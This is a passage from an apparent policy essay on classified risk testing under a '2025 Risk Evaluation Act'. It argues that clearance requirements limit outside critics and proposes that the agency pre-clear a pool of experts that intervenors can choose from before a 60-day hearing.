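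This arrangement puts a lot of trust in the chemist, who could not show the intervenor's members the evidence or discuss it with most colleagues. It also gives the government power over who may criticise it, since officials grant the clearances. The 2025 Risk Evaluation Act would make this worse by classifying the testing without giving an outsider's expert any right to see the results. The Act calls for classified assessments by independent third parties "to the extent feasible", but does not let critics choose the assessor.

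A background check for a clearance could easily take longer than the 60-day hearing if it began after the company applied, so the agency would need to clear a pool of experts in advance and let intervenors choose from it.
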